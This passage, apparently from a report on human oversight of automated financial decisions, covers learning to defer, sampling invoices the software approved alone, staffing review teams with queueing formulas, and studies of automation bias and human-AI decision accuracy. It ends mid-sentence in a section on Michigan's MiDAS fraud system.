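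A method called learning to defer gives each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, whether that is the software or one of the available reviewers. A model trained on past decisions estimates those chances. Sending a case to a person just because the software is unsure, by contrast, assumes that the person will do better. Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right about an application, one analyst 75% and another 90%. Under learning to defer, the case goes to the second analyst, or stays with the software if that analyst is away.

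Without limits on workload, the best analyst would be assigned nearly every case. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, were among the first to add such limits. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of one million synthetic applications to open a bank account, with decisions by 50 simulated analysts. The analysts varied in accuracy, in how closely they followed the model's score, and in how often they wrongly rejected older customers. Each could take only a set number of cases per batch, and half the team was absent in some of the 300 test scenarios.

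The simplest method, assigning cases to analysts at random, gave the lowest loss in the main test. Letting the model decide everything gave a loss of 918, on a scale where one missed fraud counts as much as about 19 false alarms. Passing the cases below the automatic-rejection band to random analysts, until their time ran out, cut this to roughly 755. Predicting each analyst's mistakes and assigning cases accordingly gave about 780. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tend to miss them. Predicting mistakes did help with teams of more predictable analysts, such as those who mostly followed the model, as long as the method assigned a whole batch at once.

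A few months later, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result with a method called DeCCaF. It needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which is all that most fraud departments have. One model estimates the chance of fraud, another estimates the chance that each analyst would be right, and a solver finds the best allocation of the whole batch within everyone's quota. The test used nine simulated analysts and six combinations of alert volume and error cost. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the leading alternative in five of the six combinations.

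In one central scenario, errors cost 4.58 per 100 alerts with the software alone, 4.0 with alerts shared out at random among the software and analysts, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. About half the saving therefore came from involving analysts, and half from giving each the right cases. The saving from giving each the right cases is less certain because no real analyst took part. The best analysts may also get the hardest cases and look worse as a result, so Alves and colleagues recommend giving everyone some random cases to compare them fairly.

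Later methods drop the assumption that an analyst is equally good all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) presents FALCON, which models how accuracy falls as work accumulates and outperformed earlier methods on several datasets. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the choice of what further information to buy. In its example, a bank pays for a customer's transaction history or a report on the device only if the expected gain in accuracy covers the fee.

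Other recent work deals with queues. A 2025 method by Lykouris and Weng controls which cases enter human review and in what order. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the cost of waiting in the routing decision. Their rule sends a case to a person when the software's chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of adding a case to the queue ÷ cost of a wrong answer).

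If a wrong answer costs £100 and a review costs £5, a person should review every case where the software is less than 95% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the cost of another review to £20, the cut-off falls to 80%. The number of staff therefore affects which errors get through as well as how quickly the work gets done. The effect is harsher with instant payments. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, a suspicious payment goes through if no analyst reaches it before the hold expires.

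Saketos and colleagues also identify a flaw in how routers learn. When the system accepts an answer, nobody checks whether it was right. A router that becomes overconfident about one kind of case stops sending those cases to people, so it no longer gets the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm uses a worst-case assumption for each kind of case until experts have reviewed enough examples. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, with experts who were always right, so its performance on invoices is an open question.

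### Routing recall and detection rate

Routing recall is the share of all wrong decisions that the system sends to a person. In the invoice example, it is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Accuracy is a poor substitute because, when 1% of invoices are wrong, a router that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents, therefore scores recall separately in its invoice-screening task and treats missed invoices as the more serious error.

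The number of errors stopped depends on recall and on the reviewers' detection rate:

errors stopped = wrong decisions × routing recall × detection rate

In the example, reviewers stop 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 490 errors. Of the 510 that get through, reviewers see and approve 210, and nobody sees the other 300. With the other rate held at 70%, each extra point of detection or routing recall stops seven more errors. Raising detection to 80% therefore stops 560 errors, while raising routing recall to 85% instead stops 595. If the two rates differ and a point of each costs the same, improving the lower one stops more errors for the same money. Even flawless reviewers could stop only 700 errors unless the router improved.

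Sending staff more invoices raises recall but takes a lot of their time. The 92,000 unseen invoices contain 300 wrong ones, about one in 307. If staff picked at random, they would have to spend 7,667 hours opening another 46,000 invoices to see 150 of the wrong ones. Invoices just below the current cut-off should have a higher error rate than a random sample, but most of the gain in recall probably has to come from better signals, such as a second model or a check of the page layout.

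### Checking the invoices nobody saw

In practice the company does not know that it missed 300 errors, because nobody opened those invoices. A random sample of the 92,000 is the most direct way to find out. If a share *p* of them is wrong, the chance that *n* random invoices are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that *p* is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, the sample must be large enough that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance if *p* were 0.5%:

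0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.6

The company therefore needs to check 598 invoices and find no errors. At ten minutes each, this takes about 100 hours, a modest addition to the 1,333 hours for exceptions.

In this example, the true error rate among unseen invoices is 0.33%, so a sample of 598 should contain about two errors, and the chance of finding none is only 14%. If the sample contains two errors, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.05%. For a 50% chance of showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the company would need to check roughly 4,000 invoices, which would take about 670 hours.

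The sample gives an even less precise estimate of routing recall. Two errors in 598 invoices are consistent with about 40 to 1,100 errors among the unseen invoices, and so with recall between 39% and 95%. Twelve monthly samples with a total of 24 errors would narrow the recall range to between 60% and 78%, provided nothing changed during the year. All these figures also assume that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 70% of errors, finding none in a sample of 598 would mean an error rate below 0.71%, not below 0.5%. It therefore makes sense to have the best reviewers check the sample.

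Old samples become less informative as suppliers, fraudsters and software change. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past checks cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. The sample-size formula can include such an assumption. If the company allows for a rise of 0.1 percentage points since the sample, it must show that the rate was below 0.4% when the sample was taken, and the required clean sample grows from 598 to 748.

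Deng also simulated what share of transactions a bank should randomly audit when it may automate only the decisions that its audits have shown to be safe. On one set of online payments, with audit results arriving three days late, people reviewed 23.2% of transactions in total when the bank audited 10%. The total rose to 27.0% when the bank audited 5%, because it had too little evidence to automate as much, and to 37.6% when it audited 30%, because the audits took up the analysts' time.

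A random sample is as likely to include a £40 invoice as a £400,000 one, so a low error rate can hide a large loss. In one set of card payments in Deng's study, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved transactions. A company can limit this risk by reviewing every invoice above a high value and a random sample of the rest.

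## Calculating how many reviewers are needed

Once a company has decided which cases a person should open, it can calculate how many people it needs to open them. The calculation starts from a condition that Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of cases that need review in a period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs to review one case at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito wrote the formula for institutions such as patent offices and courts, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. For an accounts-payable department, it is close to simple arithmetic, and the main difficulty is finding realistic values for *L* and *C*.

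### From cases to staff

In the invoice example, reviewers receive 8,000 exceptions a month, and the earlier estimates allowed 10 minutes to check each one. Reviewers also need about two minutes to record what they looked at and the reasons for their decision, which makes 12 minutes a case and 1,600 hours a month.

The company pays each full-time reviewer for 160 hours a month. Leave, training and meetings take 30% of that, so 112 hours remain. Cases shouldn't fill all 112, because the team could then never catch up after a busy week. If the company plans for 85% utilisation, meaning that cases take up 85% of the 112 hours, each reviewer supplies 160 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 95.2 hours. Dividing 1,600 hours by 95.2 gives 16.8, so the company needs 17 FTE.

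| Work | Hours a month | FTE, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 exceptions at 12 minutes | 1,600 | 17 |
| The same, plus 100 hours of sampling | 1,700 | 18 |
| The same, plus sampling and a five-minute second approval of 800 large invoices | 1,767 | 19 |
| All 100,000 invoices at three minutes | 5,000 | 53 |
| 4,000 harder exceptions at 18 minutes | 1,200 | 13 |

The sampling is the monthly check of about 600 invoices that the software approved alone. In the last row, better automation halves the number of exceptions by clearing the easy ones. The remaining cases take longer, so the company still needs 13 people, and cutting the team from 17 to nine would leave it four short. The exception rate can change the total much more. At 18.4%, the average that Ardent Partners reported, the same company would have 18,400 exceptions and need 39 FTE.

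The 85% utilisation figure is a choice, and a higher one would require fewer reviewers but make cases wait longer. Fifteen people could do the 1,600 hours of work if cases filled 95% of their available time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory to show that the average wait rises with ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. This factor is 5.3 for 17 reviewers and 20 for 15, so cutting two jobs would make the average exception wait about four times as long.

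### When the team is too small

If the company hires only 12 reviewers, they supply 1,142 hours, or 71% of the time needed to review the exceptions. Either they leave about 2,300 exceptions unopened each month, or they open all 8,000 and spend 8.6 minutes on each instead of 12. Managers can easily miss the second outcome because every invoice still has an approval. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

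Capping review hours can protect the depth of review. In Naito's proposed design, reviewers stop at the cap and unfinished work carries over to the next period, so cases can miss their deadlines. With 17 reviewers, the cap would be 1,618 hours a month. If the work rose by 10% to 1,760 hours, the backlog would grow by about 700 invoices a month. After six months, a new exception would wait roughly 16 days, slightly longer than the median company in APQC's data takes to send payment.

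Hiring more reviewers is enough if the extra work is a one-off. If the work keeps growing by a percentage each year while the team grows by a fixed number of people, Naito proves that the work must eventually exceed capacity. At 30% annual growth, doubling a fixed-size team delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument applies to institutions where anyone can easily submit work using AI. A company has more control over its invoice volume, because most invoices follow from its own orders. A lender that takes online applications from the public is closer to Naito's conditions.

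### How long a review should take

Each minute added to the review time means this company needs another 1.4 FTE, so the 12-minute figure should be checked more carefully than it usually is. Logs of past review times are misleading if the team was overloaded. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers with a long queue rationally check fewer of the software's outputs and spend less time on those they do check. A company that takes its review time from such a period will conclude that it has enough staff. It would do better to time reviewers on a sample of cases when they have no queue.

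The time per case should also include rework. An invoice that a reviewer wrongly approves may come back as a supplier dispute or a refund claim, often to the same team. If a quick check takes three minutes but one case in five later needs 50 minutes of rework, the average case takes 13 minutes, more than the full 12-minute review. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking plus expected rework takes less time than doing the work by hand and enough cases go through the AI.

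They also give a formula for how the chance of missing an error falls as review time *r* increases:

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × exp(−κ*r*)

*p*₀ is the chance that an output contains an error before review, *p*∞ is the chance that an error remains however long the review lasts, and κ is the reviewer's skill at checking. The formula assumes that each extra minute helps less than the one before. Nobody has fitted it to invoices, but it allows a rough comparison of the first and fourth rows of the table. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of wrong invoices in ten minutes of checking and could never catch more than 90%. In three minutes, they would catch about 33%. Checking all 100,000 invoices for three minutes each would therefore stop about 330 of the 1,000 wrong ones, while a proper review of the exceptions would stop 490 with about a third of the staff.

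A realistic review time also gives a limit on each reviewer's workload, which in this example is 476 cases a month, or 34 for each full day the reviewer is available. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. Managers would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. When the load passes the limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

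The report gives no figure for the limit. Naito suggests that an organisation find it from its own records by plotting missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals against daily workload, then keep the workload below the point where errors begin to rise.

### Deadlines and the Erlang C formula

Monthly totals work well enough for exceptions that can wait a few days. They don't work for a decision that must come within minutes, because a reviewer's free hour on Friday is no help to a case that arrived on Tuesday. For these the standard tool is the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to work out how often callers will find every line or operator busy. It needs five quantities:

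- λ is the average number of cases that arrive in an hour.
- μ is the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour.
- *c* is the number of reviewers on duty.
- *a* = λ ÷ μ is the workload, expressed as the number of reviewers it would keep fully busy.
- ρ = *a* ÷ *c* is utilisation, which must be below 1.

The formula, as in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), gives the probability *P* that a new case finds every reviewer busy. It is easier to read in three steps, where *c*! means *c* × (*c* − 1) × … × 1:

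*B* = *a*ᶜ ÷ (*c*! × (1 − ρ))

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

*P* = *B* ÷ (*S* + *B*)

The mean wait before a reviewer opens the case is then *P* ÷ (*c*μ − λ).

Suppose a company's purchasing agents send 30 orders an hour to people for approval, and each order takes six minutes to review. Then λ is 30, μ is 10 and *a* is 3. Three reviewers could keep up only if they were always busy. They can't make up the time lost when one of them has no case, so the queue grows without limit. With four reviewers, *B* is 13.5 and *S* is 13, so *P* is 13.5 ÷ 26.5 = 0.51. The mean wait is 0.51 ÷ 10 hours, or 3.1 minutes.

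| Reviewers on duty | Mean wait, 30 cases an hour | Waiting over 10 minutes | Mean wait, 36 cases an hour | Waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No limit | – | No limit | – |
| 4 | 3.1 minutes | 9.6% | 11.8 minutes | 40% |
| 5 | 43 seconds | 0.8% | 1.8 minutes | 4.0% |
| 6 | 12 seconds | 0.07% | 29 seconds | 0.4% |

With four reviewers, a 20% rise in volume increases utilisation from 75% to 90% and almost quadruples the wait. With five, the wait stays under two minutes. A team of five is idle for 40% of its time on an ordinary day, but that spare capacity keeps the wait short when volume rises.

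Large teams need proportionately less spare capacity. One of the textbook's examples is a system with 1,029 servers and enough work to keep 1,000 of them busy. Only 26% of arrivals have to wait, though utilisation is 97%. A common rule of thumb sets the number of reviewers at *a* + β√*a*, where *a* is the workload, measured as the average number of reviewers it would keep busy, and β depends on how much waiting the organisation will accept. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) calls this square-root safety staffing. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) finds that the rule comes within one server of the exact answer when the target is a given share of cases delayed. If five reviewers suit a workload of three, the rule gives 37 for a workload of 30, whereas scaling up in proportion would give 50.

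The same effect lengthens waits when a small team is divided. If the four reviewers split into two pairs, each taking half the cases, the mean wait rises from 3.1 to 7.7 minutes, because one pair can be idle while the other has a queue. The company should be aware of this delay if it has reviewers specialize, though the delay may be worth accepting if specialists decide better or faster.

### Comparing the wait with the reversal window

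How long a case can wait depends on its reversal window. In a procurement example from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents while they run, the software suspends any purchase order of €50,000 or more and sends it to a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, change or deny it. If the manager doesn't decide in time, the software denies the order. Besanson uses the Erlang C formula to judge whether this counts as oversight, and concludes that it doesn't work if the expected wait exceeds the window.

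That test is too lenient, because a mean wait well inside the window can hide many cases that miss it. The chance that a case waits longer than a time *t* is

*P* × exp(−(*c*μ − λ)*t*)

as *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives for a different kind of queue, that of requests to a language model. With four reviewers and 30 cases an hour, the mean wait of 3.1 minutes is less than a third of the ten-minute window, yet nearly one order in ten waits longer than ten minutes. Even in Besanson's own simulation, where two operators take six minutes a case and are busy only 42% of the time, the formula puts about 3.6% of cases over ten minutes.

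The reviewer must also finish within the window. Erlang C assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If the mean is six minutes, 19% of reviews take more than ten minutes, not counting time in the queue, and hiring more reviewers doesn't change that. The company would have to lengthen the hold or pause the countdown when a reviewer opens the case.

Besanson insists that the software deny by default any request nobody reviews in time, because approving such requests would remove human review at the busiest moments. An attacker could cause that lapse in review by flooding the queue.

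Denying requests by default can still cause harm. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until tomorrow, but a factory may stop if the software denies an order for a missing part. Somebody then has to resubmit the order, which adds to the queue. Default denial would be worse in lending. An applicant whom the software refused because every underwriter was busy has received a solely automated refusal, and the lender would have to provide the safeguards that apply to such refusals. A lender should probably leave the application pending instead.

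If the wait is too long, the company can also reduce the number of cases. Besanson suggests telling the agents the rules in advance so that they propose fewer orders that need approval. With four reviewers, halving the cases from 36 to 18 an hour would cut the wait from 11.8 minutes to about 21 seconds, a bigger improvement than adding a fifth reviewer. Besanson also suggests a stricter trigger that escalates cases earlier, but this could lengthen the wait because, as the same paper notes, stricter triggers send people more cases. Some companies loosen the trigger when they are short of staff. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) reports that OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds for this reason. Loosening the trigger for payments shortens the queue but lets more errors through unseen.

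### Minimum cover

Some staffing requirements don't depend on volume. A small company with 200 exceptions a month has only 40 hours of review, less than half of one person's job. But it still needs two people, because segregation of duties requires one person to resolve an exception and another to release the payment. If each is away on 12% of working days, independently of the other, both are present on only 77% of days. Training a third person raises the share of days with at least two present to 96%. All three can spend most of their time on other work, so adding the third costs much less than a full salary. These percentages are too high for late December, when everyone wants to be away at the same time.

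To keep five reviewers on duty throughout a 160-hour working month, the company needs 800 hours of attendance. It should divide this by 112 hours per FTE, not 95.2, because the fifth reviewer already provides the slack that the 85% utilisation was meant to provide. The result is 7.1, so the company needs eight FTE. Multiplying cases by minutes per case would have given 480 hours and six FTE, enough to keep only four people on duty.

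Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time reviewer is available for 112 × 12 = 1,344 hours, so the seat needs 6.5 FTE. The usual figure of about six would be right if leave, training and meetings took 24% of paid time instead of 30%. Five such seats would need 33 people, many of whom would work nights with almost nothing to review. For purchase orders, it may make more sense to deny large overnight orders by default and have buyers resubmit them the next day.

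### Bursts, hard cases and tired reviewers

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently, but real cases often arrive together, at the end of the month or after a software fault. If a failed upload raises 20 escalations at once, the last one waits about 18 minutes even if all five reviewers start out free. Daily or weekly averages will not show this. A company that has kept the times of past escalations can replay them in a simulation with different numbers of reviewers, which takes little effort and needs fewer assumptions.

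Uneven difficulty can matter as much as volume. For a single reviewer, or a team treated as one, the formula in Bartolucci and Vivo is

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *k*²)/2 × mean review time

where *k* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. Suppose one reviewer receives four cases an hour and takes exactly 12 minutes over each. Utilisation is 80% and the mean wait is 24 minutes. A new AI assistant then cuts nine cases in ten to five minutes, but the tenth takes an hour because the assistant's mistake has to be found and put right. The average falls to 10.5 minutes and utilisation to 70%, so a manager looking at either number would see an improvement. The mean wait rises to 42.5 minutes.

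Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the variance wedge. It is less likely in a team that was close to overload before the AI arrived, because even a small saving in average time then greatly shortens the queue. They also warn that the shortage is often of a few senior people's time rather than the whole team's. A company with 17 reviewers, only two of whom can judge a suspected forgery, should do a separate calculation for those two.

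All these formulas assume that reviewers' speed and accuracy stay the same however long the queue is. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) names this as a limitation of its model and suggests that speed or accuracy may fall as the backlog grows. If so, sending people more cases can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds such an effect for AI coding agents, with the safest outcome at an escalation rate below 100%, but its reviewers are simulated. Whether the effect occurs in practice depends on how fatigue affects real reviewers, which the staffing formulas leave out.

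### Why a ratio of people to agents is a poor rule

Consultancies often express staffing as a number of agents per person. According to McKinsey's *The agentic organization*, two to five people can supervise 50 to 100 agents running a process such as closing the books, which works out to between 10 and 50 agents per person. The article's evidence for this is its authors' experience. A scenario in McKinsey's *Banking’s agentic AI opportunity* has about 20 agents for each human.

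The number of agents doesn't measure the amount of work. Engineers could process the 100,000 invoices with one agent, or with 20 that each handle 5,000. Either way, the company would have the same 8,000 exceptions and need the same 17 reviewers, but the ratio would change from 17 reviewers per agent to slightly more than one agent per reviewer. If the company assigned one reviewer to every 20 agents, the 20-agent setup would have a single reviewer, who could open 476 of the 8,000 exceptions.

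Agents doing the same job can also need different amounts of review. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that experts will review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. Reviewing 20% instead of 10% doubles the hours of review for the same number of agents. The article also estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent in banking, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's computation.

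Other writers say the ratio should be worked out for each job. Microsoft's *AI at work* advises managers to look for the best ratio for each task or project. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that *span of control*, the older management term for how many subordinates one person can direct, depends on the goal, the field, and how the organisation weighs cost against reliability. It adds that the number of agents one expert can oversee should depend on fatigue and an acceptable error rate.

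The number of questions each agent asks can change too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. In that model, an agent with other work to do while it waits loses little by asking early, so giving agents more independent work can increase the number of questions they send. A company that expands its agents' duties may therefore need more reviewers even if it adds no agents and keeps the same escalation rules.

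## How often reviewers catch the system's mistakes

The invoice example allows reviewers 12 minutes for each exception and assumes they catch 70% of the wrong invoices they open. A company can hire all 17 reviewers, give them the full time for every case, and still have a lower detection rate. If they caught 40%, they would stop 280 of the 700 wrong invoices they open instead of 490, for the same salary cost.

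### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. For example, a clerk makes an error of commission by paying a duplicate invoice because the software recommends it. It is an error of omission if the clerk resolves a price difference that the software flagged but misses an unflagged change to the supplier's bank account.

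Automation bias also affects experts. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classification beside each one. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. But the bias seems weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks suited to their field. Crowdworker experiments may therefore overstate automation bias in accounts payable, although a clerk with a daily target, like a crowdworker, gains from finishing quickly.

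Another cause is that errors can be rare. In the invoice example, a reviewer opens 34 exceptions a day and about three of them are wrong. If the software were right 99.5% of the time and the same reviewer checked its output, they would see a wrong invoice about once in 200 cases, or once every six days. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after many accurate outputs as one way human oversight goes wrong. The evidence that people overlook what automation fails to flag comes largely from aviation and other monitoring work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An invoice clerk opens one case at a time and can take a break, so vigilance may decline more slowly in finance, but better software will still give reviewers less practice at finding mistakes.

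The same report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An invoice system that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to reject similarly makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing.

Pay can discourage people from looking for a system's mistakes. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. Explanations could reveal that the AI had penalised women or non-White borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants still asked for the AI's risk predictions but avoided the explanations.

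### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train two versions of a recommendation system, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality to predict performance and a "fair" one that did not.

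In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 were randomly assigned to work without software, 474 to see grades from the fair version of the software, and 477 to see grades from the generic version. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals did not defer to the software much. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either version of the software, and on average they earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias.

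The biased advice still affected their choices. The group without software favoured women. People using the fair version showed no gender preference, while those using the generic version discriminated against women and also favoured Germans over Italians. The professionals followed the generic version as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that, under the EU's AI Act, overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but these professionals' awareness of the software's flaw did not stop it from influencing them.

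The results also show why a high override rate is poor evidence of good oversight. These reviewers rejected a lot of advice, but often because of their own preferences rather than because the advice was discriminatory. A real underwriter could do more, for example by opening a file or phoning an applicant, and would have more than a few euros at stake. But a real underwriter also has an employer to please. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines.

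### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

Adding a person can reduce accuracy even if that person catches many errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). For decision tasks alone, this second difference was −0.27.

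Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. For pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

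The earlier formula for the override rate helps to explain this pattern. With *e* again as the error rate, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected, review improves accuracy only when

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those errors, the review lowers overall accuracy when the reviewer wrongly rejects more than 3.7% of the correct recommendations. If only 0.5% are wrong, the limit falls to 0.35%. Few reviewers are that precise, so reviewing very good software can easily reduce accuracy. The review may still be worthwhile, because some mistakes cost far more than others and accuracy counts them all equally. For example, a clerk who wrongly holds ten invoices for a day but stops one £50,000 fraud lowers the department's accuracy and still saves it a lot of money.

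Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up with *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. Almost none of these experiments were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed this comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, as they would in a department where software compares the figures and a clerk phones the supplier. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments varied too much to predict a particular finance team's results from either average.

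### Lending and purchasing studies in which review helped

Reviewers are more likely to improve on software when they have information the software lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a radiology experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

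A Chinese small-business lender provides detailed evidence of the same effect. From 2021 to mid-2023, its software decided every application alone. The lender then brought back loan officers, partly because a cap on interest rates limited what it could charge risky borrowers. The software now recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the software's terms.

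On average the officers added to profit, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. They added more when their notes recorded facts that are hard to put in a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was in a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and were under pressure to catch up.

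Officers also added less value during peak hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues treat as signs of mental fatigue. The effects of fatigue and distrust of the software ranged from 3.8% to 23.8% of the standard deviation, so the largest was worth about 1.4% of the amount lent. These are correlations, and because the study covers only approved loans, it leaves out the good borrowers whom officers turned away.

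The lender is also an example of how an organisation can lose skills. After two and a half years of full automation, it filled the new posts with experienced officers from other institutions rather than its former staff. This way of hiring works only while other lenders still train people. There is less evidence on whether individual reviewers lose skill by relying on software, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not settle the question.

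Field experiments support the value of human review in lending. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Together they did better than either alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the reasons made their overrides more accurate without substantially increasing the number of overrides. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators' decisions improved when they had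 both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports a comparable result in purchasing. In a field experiment at an American car-parts retail chain, staff could adjust the forecasts that the stock-ordering software used. Profits rose by 4.92% on average, and the adjustments helped most with high-margin products and those with little sales history.

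According to the same overview, many people waste such knowledge by giving the software's forecast the same weight every time. If the software forecasts demand for 100 chairs and such a buyer expects 140, the buyer would settle on the same number in between whether they had just heard about a new office or were only guessing. These people therefore rely on the software too much when they know something useful and too little when they don't. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the software uses reduced this habit.

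*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes an experiment in which 150 loan specialists judged which applicants would repay, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. The specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI already had. Those who saw only whether the AI's score was above 50% were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and six points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

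The simpler signal probably improved the specialists' accuracy by getting them to follow the AI more consistently, since the AI was more accurate than they were. Their accuracy was still about six points below what the best use of the AI's score would have achieved. The improvement doesn't show that they became better at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

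Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. In many cases MiDAS also issued the fraud finding, with no person involved. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and a later settlement paid $20 million to those who sued.

The Ford School puts the system's error rate at 93%. That figure comes from an early, partial review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports. The state's final review separated the cases that the computer had decided alone from those it had passed to an investigator. The results are in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination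 cases* (2017):

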